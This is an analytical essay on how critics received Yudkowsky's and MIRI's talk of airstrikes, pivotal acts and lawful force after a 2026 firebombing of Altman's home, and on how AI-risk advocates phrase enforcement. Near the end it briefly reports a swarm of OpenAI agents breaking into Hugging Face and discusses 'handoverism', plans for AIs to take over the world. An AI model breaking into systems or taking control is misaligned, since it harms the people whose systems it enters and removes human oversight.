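After the attack, Yudkowsky took up the question in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, starting with the practical answer. He argued that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet from whoever built it. By contrast, cities can try different rules about cigarette smoke because it harms people nearby. If data centers were legal only in Iceland, a company could go there to build the superintelligence that kills everyone.

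He also thinks no single person or company is essential. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. And if the researcher about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

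Yudkowsky thinks that if somebody shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only a little later. In many other causes a small success does some good, as when stopping one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly cooler. He compared a person who turns to violence out of desperation to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

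His standard for a pivotal act had already ruled out an attack on one laboratory. He also pointed out that people in 1945 who expected nuclear war didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere. They built a system of treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it although they hated each other.

Yudkowsky also argued that violence damages the cause it is meant to help, because the public and politicians lose sympathy for the side that commits it. Some accelerationists had taunted people who fear extinction for not being violent, both before and after the attack. He told young readers that their opponents wouldn't goad them into anything that would slow AI down. A commenter pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay, which slightly weakens his evidence,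 but his advice doesn't depend on that post.

### Does "it wouldn't work" mean "it's wrong"?

Many readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky argued against violence mostly on the grounds that it wouldn't work. One commenter on the essay reported that people had asked whether Yudkowsky would think terrorism worth it if it were practical. He said no, and linked to his older essay about why the ends don't justify the means among humans. He had also explained that he relied on the practical argument, that violence wouldn't save anyone, because it answers people who would find a moral appeal unconvincing too.

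Arguing that terrorism wouldn't work is a sensible way to talk to somebody who is thinking about violence and has already set morality aside, but everyone else hears the argument too. The same participant noted that people get nervous when they hear a long version of it, because they expected to hear that terrorism is wrong. Somebody who reasons outside the usual moral rules might reach a surprising conclusion next time. Yudkowsky's 2023 remark about secretly bombing the Wuhan laboratory makes this worry reasonable.

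The participant suggested, without being sure, that the ordinary rule against murder still serves a purpose in an emergency, because people need to be able to trust one another, most of all when the world is in danger. This would be a stronger reply to Dossier's writer than the practical argument alone, because it explains why even someone who cares mainly about results should keep the rule.

Others doubted that the practical argument is as strong as Yudkowsky made it. One commenter wrote that delay has value if it gives people more time to pass laws or learn how to align AI. This commenter wasn't defending violence, but wanted more local campaigns, such as efforts to restrict data centers. Still, if even a few months help, a setback to one company has some value, although Yudkowsky implied it was worthless. Another commenter pointed out that some local efforts help to build a coalition for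 worldwide rules, while political violence makes that harder. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't need to claim that delay is worthless, because violence can still be counterproductive if it reduces the support the movement needs for a ban.

A reader who broadly agreed with the essay thought the comparison with puppies would not persuade the people who most need persuading. Altman affects the speed of AI development, and an attacker probably thinks that removing him would gain time, whereas puppies have nothing to do with cancer. The reader suggested a closer comparison, a parent who kills cigarette smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from coming back, because smokers are connected with cancer but killing them would not help the daughter.

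Yudkowsky had also written that nonviolent movements are statistically more successful, especially in countries with working police, but he cited no study. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work, 80% confident that violent ones don't, and only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. He found no good evidence on mostly peaceful movements with a few violent members, which is the relevant case here. He guessed that an entirely peaceful movement does best.

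Skeptics objected that some of that research comes from laboratory experiments, which may not predict real politics, and that scholars may be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. One commenter cited the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, because some former members later got good university jobs. Another answered that those careers don't show that the group achieved its aims. The American Revolution is a harder case for anyone who says violence always fails, but Yudkowsky's claim was narrower. He was talking about movements in countries with functioning police and about a problem that, in his view, no local victory can solve.

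One reader asked what happens when the law refuses to act, which is also Dossier's question. Another answered that, from Yudkowsky's point of view, humanity goes extinct, perhaps with some dignity, and added that anyone who tried to stop AI by force without a government would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which would be much harder than winning a vote. On this view, doomers would lose the argument and die along with everyone else. That may be bleak, but it is consistent, and it directly answers the claim that doomers can't say what they would do.

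### What counts as lawful force?

Yudkowsky's distinction between a treaty and a firebomb depends on whether people can predict and avoid the force, as well as on who uses it. He wrote that people can do this in a well-run country, where the state's force comes from a short list of sources whose rules they can learn. A person who pays taxes can expect not to be shot over them. The law may still be terrible, as in his example of a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest, but the peasant at least knows how to avoid punishment. People can't protect themselves this way from firebombs, because they can't learn the rules of every stranger who might throw one.

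Yudkowsky applied this to Altman. In his view, Altman, like everyone else, should be told not to build a superintelligence, and should have to fear force only from his government and only if he breaks that rule. Yudkowsky wanted him to know the rule in advance and obey it, so that nobody would ever use force.

One commenter objected that states don't always behave this way. In the English Civil War, he argued, Parliament used force against the king because the king was breaking the established rules, so the government was the less lawful side. A reader from Russia found Yudkowsky's distinction strangely hard to accept, and realized the next day that this was because he lived there. He wrote that Russian officials make laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. But he also said that Russian dissidents, at least before the war in Ukraine, mostly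 rejected violence because the government is better at it.

These objections limit the argument but don't refute it, since Yudkowsky had said he was describing an ideal state, not every actual country. They matter more for a worldwide treaty, because some of the governments enforcing it would be the kind the Russian reader described, and their people would have to trust them to use their new powers over computing only against dangerous AI.

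The definition also makes the airstrike clause easier to defend. If lawful force just means force that people can predict and avoid, an alliance can make a bombing lawful by announcing it early enough, since even a country that never joined the treaty could avoid the attack by obeying its terms. But most people also ask whether a government that threatens them has any right to give the order.

Pivotal acts are an even harder case for this distinction, and Yudkowsky left them out of the essay. A developer who sent tiny machines to destroy the world's GPUs would be a private group using force without a public rule, a warning or anyone's permission. By the standard he set in 2026, this would be unlawful force. He also couldn't defend it on the grounds that it would work, since he wrote that only force "that has the shape of law" could solve the problem. He no longer argues for such an act, so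 he isn't contradicting his present policy. But critics who wanted to show that he had once contemplated lawless force could have made a much better case with the GPU example than with the airstrikes.

### Was the airstrike clause violent rhetoric?

Critics instead returned to Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Shapira invited people to argue on his podcast that those who fear extinction from AI had called for violence, and two men accepted. John Alioto, an independent AI engineer, said Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped create the moment. Steven Balik, an investor who bets on share prices falling, told Shapira that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff".

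Shapira said that doomers do act as if extinction is an urgent risk, but that they don't call for lawless violence. He said they do support force as a last resort against somebody who flagrantly breaks an established policy, which he called standard for any proposal to govern anything. He spoke of enforcement against "a violator" of an international treaty that countries had voted for democratically.

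Alioto replied, "you're restating his position incorrectly", and he was right about the text. Yudkowsky didn't require a democratic vote and, as Alioto objected, made no exception for countries that hadn't signed. He and Shapira then discussed what would change if the United Nations voted for the treaty. A treaty with that backing would be much closer to ordinary law enforcement, but by then Shapira was defending an improved version of Yudkowsky's clause.

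Alioto's own charge was also weaker than it first sounded. At the start of the conversation he told Shapira that it "makes no sense" to hold him culpable for other people's crimes, so his complaint was about the wording. The two discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of airstrikes. That phrase would have caused less trouble, but it would have hidden what the deterrent was, and Yudkowsky wanted other countries to understand the threat in advance.

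When Shapira said they had spent the whole conversation establishing that nobody was really calling for bombing, Balik replied that he would call Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes. He also thought Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air". Balik's main complaint was with AI companies, which he said talk like mystics while ordinary people feel left out of the money. He wanted them to explain in practical terms what they are building and whom it helps.

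Someone can think a policy is violent, as a war is violent, without thinking that the person who proposed it encouraged a stranger to commit arson. The airstrike clause is violent in that sense, and Yudkowsky never denied that it involved force. To establish that he encouraged arson, critics would need to show that the article leads readers to private attacks. Its text suggests otherwise, since it asks governments to act. Debating the wording can't settle whether some readers miss this, because that depends on how people behave.

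### What researchers on extremism say

Jordyn Abrams, who writes about extremism for Tech Policy Press, thinks talk of the end of the world "may be worsening" political violence by opponents of technology, because people who expect an apocalypse may tolerate more risk and accept more extreme actions. She compares this with the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to justify brutality, and with Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who thought industrial society was leading to disaster and mailed bombs for almost twenty years. She also mentions the Zizians, a group that reports link to six deaths.

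Unlike Dossier's writer, Abrams puts much of the responsibility on the industry. She quotes Altman's warning to a Senate committee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk's description of AI as a fundamental risk to civilization. Altman had suggested that a magazine profile might have contributed to the attack. Dossier's writer, Abrams and Altman each pointed to a different kind of speech, but none of them showed that it had led the suspect to act.

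Abrams cites the suspect's podcast interview and writes that "this mindset" later led him to attack. The interview shows that he already held the belief. But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anybody, so such a belief can't be enough to explain violence, though it might slightly raise the risk among people who are already unstable. Researchers could test this by studying what sets violent people apart from others with similar beliefs, but she cites no such study. The comparison with the Islamic State is also flawed, because its leaders ordered killings, whereas PauseAI's members, by Shapira's account, told the suspect not to commit violence.

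Even if the defendant was psychotic, as his defense claims, he could still have taken ideas from the people around him, and the belief that AI will soon kill everyone might have made a frightening delusion worse. But psychosis would make the attack poor evidence of how that belief affects most people who hold it. Yudkowsky made this point about what critics call "stochastic terrorism", the idea that hostile speech will eventually prompt someone to attack even if nobody can predict who. He accepted that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but thought nobody could expect them to succeed every time because mental illness is so common. He refused to let the possible reaction of "any madman" decide what people may say about a danger to everyone.

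Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, describes other attacks and plots in the same months. Extinction doesn't explain most of them.

| Incident in 2026 | What is known about the motive | Link to fear of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April: a man fires 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman | A note reading "NO DATA CENTERS"; Gibson had backed a local data center | None reported |
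| 10 April: the firebomb at Altman's home | The suspect's document about AI and "impending extinction"; his lawyer cites psychosis | Strong, if prosecutors are right about the document |
| Days later: gunfire at Altman's home, which Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, also reported | Dossier reports two arrests but no motive | Unknown |
| June: an alleged plot to attack a UFC fight at the White House with drones | One suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose many complaints included data centers' use of water | None reported |

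Dossier's headline treated the gunfire as another case of followers acting on the ideology, without evidence of what the two people arrested believed. The shooting in Indianapolis, four days before the firebombing, apparently concerned a building project. The victim was a local politician, and nothing in the note suggests that the gunman cared about superintelligence. People can become violent over AI because they worry about their electricity bills, water or neighborhood, or because they distrust the people in charge.

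Abrams draws on a framework by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who describes three sources of grievance: changes in the economy, in the power of governments and institutions, and in people's social and personal lives. He adds what he calls an "accountability gap". When an algorithm denies somebody a benefit, for example, there may be no identifiable person who made the decision. He thinks people may then turn their anger on visible targets, such as executives, politicians and buildings. The framework explains why an attacker might choose a famous chief executive, but it doesn't measure how much each condition contributes to violence. If it is right, the critics of doomers may have been looking at a small part of the problem.

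The two articles by Abrams lead to different advice. In July she asked AI leaders to base what they say "on facts and not fear". That is reasonable advice for an executive who exaggerates a danger to sound important. It doesn't help someone who has looked at the evidence and concluded that extinction is likely, because that person would have to hide the conclusion to avoid frightening people.

In June she had asked governments to respond to people's complaints. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops, and fourteen states were considering moratoriums on new data centers. She argued that such measures might relieve some of the anger that drives violence, since people are more likely to turn to it when they think nobody will listen. She also criticized the police for watching local opponents of data centers as possible national security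 threats, and wanted them to focus narrowly on signs that somebody intends violence. On PauseAI's server, that would have meant looking into one ambiguous message and leaving alone the many people who had only argued that AI is dangerous.

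## Did the reception change the field's vocabulary and public messages?

Long before the attack on Altman's home, people were asking Yudkowsky and MIRI to choose their words more carefully. MIRI's public language changed a great deal between 2021 and 2026. In 2021 its researchers were discussing what a developer should do with a very powerful AI, and by 2026 they were asking governments to forbid anyone to build one. Hostile coverage does not seem to have caused this change. Yudkowsky had left pivotal acts out of his public message before most journalists could have heard of them, and MIRI kept airstrikes in its proposals even though outsiders attacked them more than anything else it proposed.

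### Critch's attempt to replace the term

The earliest serious criticism of the vocabulary came from inside the field. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch wrote that he knew people around effective altruism and the rationalist movement who argued, sometimes jokingly, that one team with a safe AGI should "forcibly (even if nonviolently)" shut down every other AGI project. He thought their arguments were flawed and that the idea harmed any institution that adopted it.

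Critch repeated his main reasons that June in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. If a laboratory intended to burn the world's GPUs, he argued, other laboratories would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they would hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate property rights and national borders. Critch thought a chief executive would find such people unnerving, since one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and try to use the AI against the company. He was therefore already worried about others' reactions a year before the TIME article, but he was predicting those of rival developers and employers.

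Critch proposed that people aim for a "pivotal process" instead of a pivotal act. His example was an "AI immune system", in which computers everywhere become much harder to hack and a worldwide network of devices can send out an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He thought the shared version would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to alarm the rest of the world or fill a laboratory with people who think like "villains".

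Yudkowsky answered with a list of sarcastic questions. He asked who would control the "world global dictatorship" that ran the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary", and he referred Critch to "Politics and the English Language", George Orwell's essay on how vague political language hides unpleasant facts. Another reader thought a non-nuclear pulse would still need an explosive warhead, so the immune system would really be a missile-launching system. The reader asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China.

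Yudkowsky was right that a gentler name doesn't make the devices less violent. But Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the immune system would be enough, because his point was about who would be responsible for it. Yudkowsky's treaty relies on the difference between many governments agreeing to destroy hardware and one company deciding to do it, so it is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to melting the GPUs. Yudkowsky didn't mention Critch in the TIME article and may well have reached the idea by himself.

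Others in the field disliked "pivotal act" for different reasons. One commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* wanted people to stop using the term because it drew an artificial line between pivotal actions and all other useful ones, and replaced a messy problem with a tidy but harder one. Raemon, who wrote the post, complained instead that people were using the term too loosely, for anything that might delay AGI by a few years or decades. A defender of "pivotal act" welcomed Critch's phrase as an addition but objected to shunning the older one. Another person on that side complained that people in AI safety already hid their real views to sound normal, and that readers could tell.

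Another early complaint was about Yudkowsky's disclaimer that he didn't plan to melt the GPUs. One reader asked whether this had "reassured a single concerned person, ever", since he was also telling people that he favored something similarly extreme. Another replied that it reassured them, because the indirect example made clear that the discussion was theoretical. Most outsiders would probably have sided with the skeptic.

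Neither "melt the GPUs" nor "pivotal act" reached the public, and even MIRI's 2024 communications strategy uses neither term. On the forums, people kept using "pivotal act" despite the criticism. A May 2026 post about using brain implants to improve human thinking still linked to Raemon's explanation of the term.

### Why MIRI turned from builders to governments

Yudkowsky announced on 1 April 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", in what Kraus calls "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. So almost a year before the TIME article, he had lost his main reason to talk about pivotal acts.

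Despair doesn't explain why Yudkowsky turned to a treaty, though. In the April post, he urged people to improve humanity's chances a little even if it was going to lose. Two months later, in *AGI Ruin*, he was still explaining why somebody would have to do something about as drastic as burning the GPUs. He had also seen little point in appealing to governments. In the 2021 discussion, he wrote that even if somebody solved alignment, there were "no grownups in government" who would understand why a pivotal act was necessary.

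Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, announced its new strategy in early 2024. He thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. But he saw "a glimmer of hope" because ChatGPT and other developments of the past year had changed what many groups were prepared to discuss, and policymakers were now talking about extinction, often quite intelligently. MIRI had therefore decided in 2023 to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and to put policy and communications ahead of technical research.

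Bourgon's account is the best direct testimony about the change, and he doesn't mention hostile press coverage in it. He was writing to supporters, so he had an obvious reason to leave out any embarrassment. Still, the dates fit his account. Yudkowsky first lost hope in alignment, then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Yudkowsky proposed the treaty in March 2023.

By his own account, Yudkowsky had thought a treaty hopeless until he saw how people responded to the Bankless podcast, so their response apparently made him more willing to ask for one.

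*Today might be my last birthday* describes the same change of mind. The writer, an advocate, used to pay little attention to governments, thinking they could not be sane enough to stop a race to superintelligence, but later decided that some officials would now listen to scientists. The reasons included the statement on extinction that hundreds of researchers had signed, endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the Nobel Prize for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns about extinction. The writer also thought the United States and China could stop the race together, because a few companies control much of the supply of AI chips.

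In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky writes that some people proposing a national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations, and he was "amazed, awed, and a little humbled" that his words might have had an effect. He also wrote that politicians were more sensible than libertarian books had led him to believe.

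The phrase "end the acute risk period" survived the change. MIRI used it in a statement of its plans from before 2021, which discussed technologies that could end the period. The term meant the years in which a developer might destroy the world. Bourgon used almost the same words in 2024 for a large international project, with governments acting instead of a developer. The phrase is much blander than "melt all GPUs". A forum reader complained that when people talk about ending a risk period with an AI, they mean "a superintelligent weapon system" that would impose somebody's will on others by physical force. This objection would apply much less to Bourgon's plan, since he wanted no superintelligence, though governments would still have to force anyone who disobeyed to comply.

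### MIRI chooses to be blunt

MIRI published its communications strategy in 2024, roughly a year after the uproar over the TIME article. The strategy's main heading was "Shut it Down", which recalls the title of that article. The objective was to persuade the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's communications manager wrote that the organization wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not shift it.

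The manager had joined a year earlier, and since then several people had recommended more diplomacy. They told MIRI to stay well within the range of acceptable opinion and save its credibility by not seeming weird. MIRI turned the advice down for these reasons:

- Many other groups were already seeking compromises. MIRI claimed that many of their employees privately agreed with it but used a watered-down message in public.
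- Audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them.
- MIRI wanted such large measures that only the full message could persuade anybody to adopt them. Legislators compromise, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive would end up too weak unless they truly believed that everyone, including their own children, might die.

MIRI accepted that people might ignore it or stop inviting it for a while. So outside criticism reached its staff, and they rejected the critics' main recommendation. This is strong evidence against the idea that ridicule made MIRI hide its views. But MIRI had also worked out how to present bluntness as an advantage, and groups under attack often claim to be braver than their rivals, so what it published afterwards is a better test.

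The strategy did include one milder request, that governments and laboratories build an "off-switch". MIRI used the term for international controls on computing power and practiced procedures that would let governments stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. An official could support this without believing that extinction is likely. The strategy doesn't mention airstrikes, and the closest it comes to force is the statement that policymakers would pass strong laws "and enforce them" once they understood the danger. But it was a plan for reaching audiences, so the omission is weak evidence about MIRI's policy.

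MIRI also decided not to put more effort into raising Yudkowsky's personal profile, "quite the opposite", and wanted to find another spokesperson. It said it was already short of his time, energy and endurance. That is believable, because if his TIME article had made him an embarrassment, MIRI would probably not have made him the co-author of its most prominent publication the following year. Some supporters did want a change of tone, though. One response to Bourgon's announcement praised Bourgon's calm arguments on a Politico podcast, hoped he would nudge Yudkowsky toward the same style, and called the tone of the TIME article not "professional enough".

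It is also unclear whether the TIME article failed with the public. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how people respond to messages about AI risk, tested the article's effect on readers and reported that its numbers were "actually pretty good". The test measured how well the article persuaded ordinary readers, so it doesn't settle whether the article alienated officials or specialists, the people MIRI most wanted to reach.

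Some readers of the strategy liked its candor but rejected its conclusion. The most detailed critic began by thanking MIRI for being straightforward, then put the chance of extinction below 20%, while people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. Gentler wording would not have answered this critic, who wanted predictions that anyone could check before the disaster and thought MIRI was trying to shut down a whole field on the basis of informal arguments and analogies.

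### The words for force

MIRI's 2024 strategy announced plans for a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to go with it. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed two years of headlines about bombing, but it kept the airstrikes and the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky had told the Guardian in 2024 that he would now phrase the nuclear part of the TIME article more carefully, but he evidently meant to change only the wording, not the position.

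Earlier in 2025, Yudkowsky, Soares and four other writers had published *The Problem*, a free introduction to MIRI's views, separate from the book. Its summary concludes that people can avert catastrophe through "a sufficiently aggressive policy response", which could mean anything from a tax to a military strike. The main text doesn't soften the danger, since it says human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods. The intended readers probably explain the vaguer wording better than fear of the press does, because Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly mentioned the bombing in a book they wanted as many people as possible to buy.

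MIRI has also drafted a treaty. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky summarizes it as a plan to collect all the hugely expensive chips that companies use to train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centers, and to let people use them only under international supervision. This is more precise than the 2023 call to track every GPU and shut down the large clusters, and it sounds much more like the control of nuclear material. Yudkowsky immediately added that it would be beneath his dignity "to pretend that this is not an invocation of force".

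| Text | How it names the goal | How it names the force | Did outside reaction cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI conversations, 2021 | A pivotal act, to "flip the gameboard" | "Melt all GPUs" | The starting point, though Yudkowsky already avoided naming the act he preferred |
| *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, 2022 | A "pivotal process" | Devices that "physically shut down" suspect equipment | No, Critch was criticizing his own field |
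| TIME article, 2023 | "Shut it all down" | "Destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | Partly, since interest in AI made a treaty seem possible |
| MIRI's communications strategy, 2024 | "Shut it Down", and an "off-switch" | Laws that governments "enforce" | MIRI heard the criticism and refused to soften its message |
| *The Problem*, 2025 | "A sufficiently aggressive policy response" | None in its list of key points | Probably not |
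| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | A ban, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight top GPUs | Readiness to bomb unregistered data centers | No, the authors kept the bombing |
| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, 2026 | A ban on superintelligence | A "conventional missile" after failed diplomacy, and force with "the shape of law" | Yes, in how Yudkowsky explained the force |

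Hostile coverage does not explain these changes. MIRI kept airstrikes in its proposals despite three years of criticism, and it dropped pivotal acts from its public messages although hardly anybody outside the field had heard of them.

That comparison can miss words that people never used because they expected a bad reaction. In 2021 Yudkowsky kept his preferred pivotal act to himself, partly because it was too far outside the Overton window. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the security company Gladstone AI, recalled similar caution from 2020 in a 2026 episode of Shapira's podcast, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Jeremie said several people at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, told them not to talk to the US government because officials would hear that AGI was going to be powerful, ignore the danger and start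 a Manhattan Project. The brothers obeyed for two weeks. This is only their side, but the people they describe feared that officials would be too enthusiastic, and a commission that advises Congress did recommend such a project in 2024.

### What critics did change

Critics changed the wording most clearly on nuclear weapons. In 2023, Yudkowsky took back the Bankless remark and defended the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. His policy was the same in 2026, but he made a point of praising the taboo and gave it much more space, writing that he is proud humanity managed to establish it.

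Yudkowsky's description of the target also changed, from a "rogue" data center in 2023 to a "noncompliant" and "unmonitored" one in 2026, which makes the strike sound more like the enforcement of a rule. He had reason to make that point, because people had accused him for three years of wanting to bomb buildings, and someone had just thrown a firebomb at Altman's home. The distinction between lawful and unlawful force, which had been an addendum to the TIME article, became the main argument of the 2026 essay.

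He also called his own side "anti-extinctionists", which makes accelerationists sound like opponents of people who are against extinction. He didn't explain the choice, but it was probably a response to the usual name, "doomer", which is mostly an insult.

Yudkowsky stood by his position on airstrikes. He acknowledged that people criticized him for using "such awfully plain words". He defended them by citing the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's warnings himself, instead of letting diplomats explain them, and mistook their polite language for weakness.

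This is a good argument for plain words in a diplomatic note. It is a weaker defense of the TIME article, because Yudkowsky wasn't speaking for a government, and no country could have learned from him what the United States would really do. His wish to be open about the need for force is a better defense of the article. He had defended "burn all GPUs" to Critch in much the same way in 2022, before the press had paid any attention to it, so his preference for alarmingly plain language isn't a response to journalists.

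The article lost Yudkowsky some support among people who knew his work. One forum reader said his doubts about Yudkowsky's judgment began with it, and called him terrible at talking about AI risk without polarizing people. This reader also remembered the article as a call for nuclear strikes, but withdrew the claim after someone told him to reread it. Another reader accepted the correction but thought it hardly mattered whether nuclear missiles were launched in the first strike or in retaliation. MIRI's staff must have known that many people felt this way, and they may well have chosen some words with those people in mind without saying so.

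Soares's public statements have changed less than their audience has. In a September 2026 essay for the news site Zeteo, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone will die. He added that a slightly weaker view, that the chance is at least 10%, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) reports that he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialized systems, such as those for cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Soares emphasizes the permitted uses more than Yudkowsky did in TIME, which might help with people who think MIRI hates technology, though the article doesn't give that as his reason.

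MIRI's message reached a very large audience in September 2026, mainly because somebody else delivered it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned online that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times column *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported more than 150 million views and a huge rise in demand for regulation. The columnist wrote that Yudkowsky had tried for years "with little luck" to publicize the danger, and he proposed naming the day after Coxon. Rob Bensinger, who manages MIRI's research communications, explained alignment to the newspaper without jargon, saying that companies know what data they put into their AIs but have very little ability to understand or control "what AIs are after". Coxon's warning was hardly milder than MIRI's, which suggests that a messenger's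 position can matter more than his vocabulary.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien were also pleased with the book's reception. They noted that the people praising it ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress. They had little reason to think their wording was keeping them out of politics.

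### How other advocates describe enforcement

Many groups now want governments to restrict the most powerful AI, but they disagree about which verb to use. In September 2026, three and a half years after publishing Yudkowsky's call to shut it all down, TIME ran *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that has shared a draft bill with congressional offices. He explained the word "prohibit" that month in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British radio station LBC. He wants to ban only superintelligence, and thinks AI in general is vital for defense, science and the economy. Yudkowsky's moratorium would have covered all large training runs, because nobody knows in advance which one will produce something dangerous. Miotti's narrower goal is much easier to defend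 in public, but inspectors would have to decide which projects are really aimed at superintelligence.

Miotti writes that the United States and its allies should "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world, beginning with bilateral agreements. "Deter" is also the central word of MAIM. Deterrence requires a threat, so Miotti is invoking one, as Yudkowsky did, in language that security officials use every day.

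He was blunter about the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had called for "pacing" AI development. He argued that reaching superintelligence more slowly would still lead to extinction. By then he could also point to politicians who had used strong words. Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced one in the United States. Vice President Vance had told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

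Other people who fear extinction prefer to talk about slowing down. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors called for a deal among the major powers. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes them as wanting a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI "slowly and safely towards superintelligence". Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish everything except the trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. The word "verified" covers how governments would detect cheating, but not how they would respond to it.

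The clearest disagreement with MIRI's language came from Jeremie Harris. In the October 2026 interview, Shapira, a member of PauseAI, asked whether the United States should "get some bombs ready in case some data centers go rogue". Harris answered that he and his brother disagreed with Yudkowsky on one point: "Certain things don't have to be said." He didn't rule out bombing data centers. The brothers want the United States to prepare ways of enforcing a deal with China, and they discussed offensive operations and deterrence with Shapira. So they object to announcing the threat in public, and would do so even if Yudkowsky's policy were correct.

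The Harris brothers also avoid the word "treaty" because a treaty would need the Senate's approval, which they think is out of reach. Instead, they expect a deadly accident, which they call an "AI Chernobyl", to bring Trump and Xi Jinping together for an emergency agreement. Jeremie's example was a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They reached this view after interviewing arms control negotiators, so it comes more from Washington's procedures than from the mockery of Yudkowsky.

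Shapira's question shows that at least one prominent PauseAI member had not learned to avoid the subject, even if it isn't evidence of the group's official policy. He had spent part of the spring defending the airstrike clause as ordinary enforcement, and in the autumn he was still willing to say "bombs" in his own voice.

Some advocates have stopped putting governments first because they think time is too short. In November 2026, Jurkovic estimated in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down. He recommended pushing AI companies toward "aggressive pacing or a pause" within six to twelve months, without government involvement. He also favored lobbying in California, and lobbying in Washington if an incident occurred that was about ten times as severe as the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging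 Face. A voluntary pause needs no airstrikes, so people who follow this plan have no reason to mention them, even if they think the threat is sensible.

The public eventually got a word for one of the fears behind the pivotal-act debate, but it came from elsewhere. In December 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, published *Being Against Handoverism*. "Handoverism" is a hostile name for plans to let AIs take charge of the world, and he asked how far Anthropic's plan, or any other laboratory's, amounts to having its own AIs take over "for the right reasons". Wei Dai had put a similar question to MIRI about its old plan for a friendly AI. A pivotal act was supposed to leave people in charge of a limited system, so the label fits MIRI's earlier ambition better than it fits melting the GPUs. The label has also become awkward for the companies, and people at OpenAI and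 Anthropic have publicly rejected it. Not building superintelligent AIs at all is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handing over control and isn't at least as bad.
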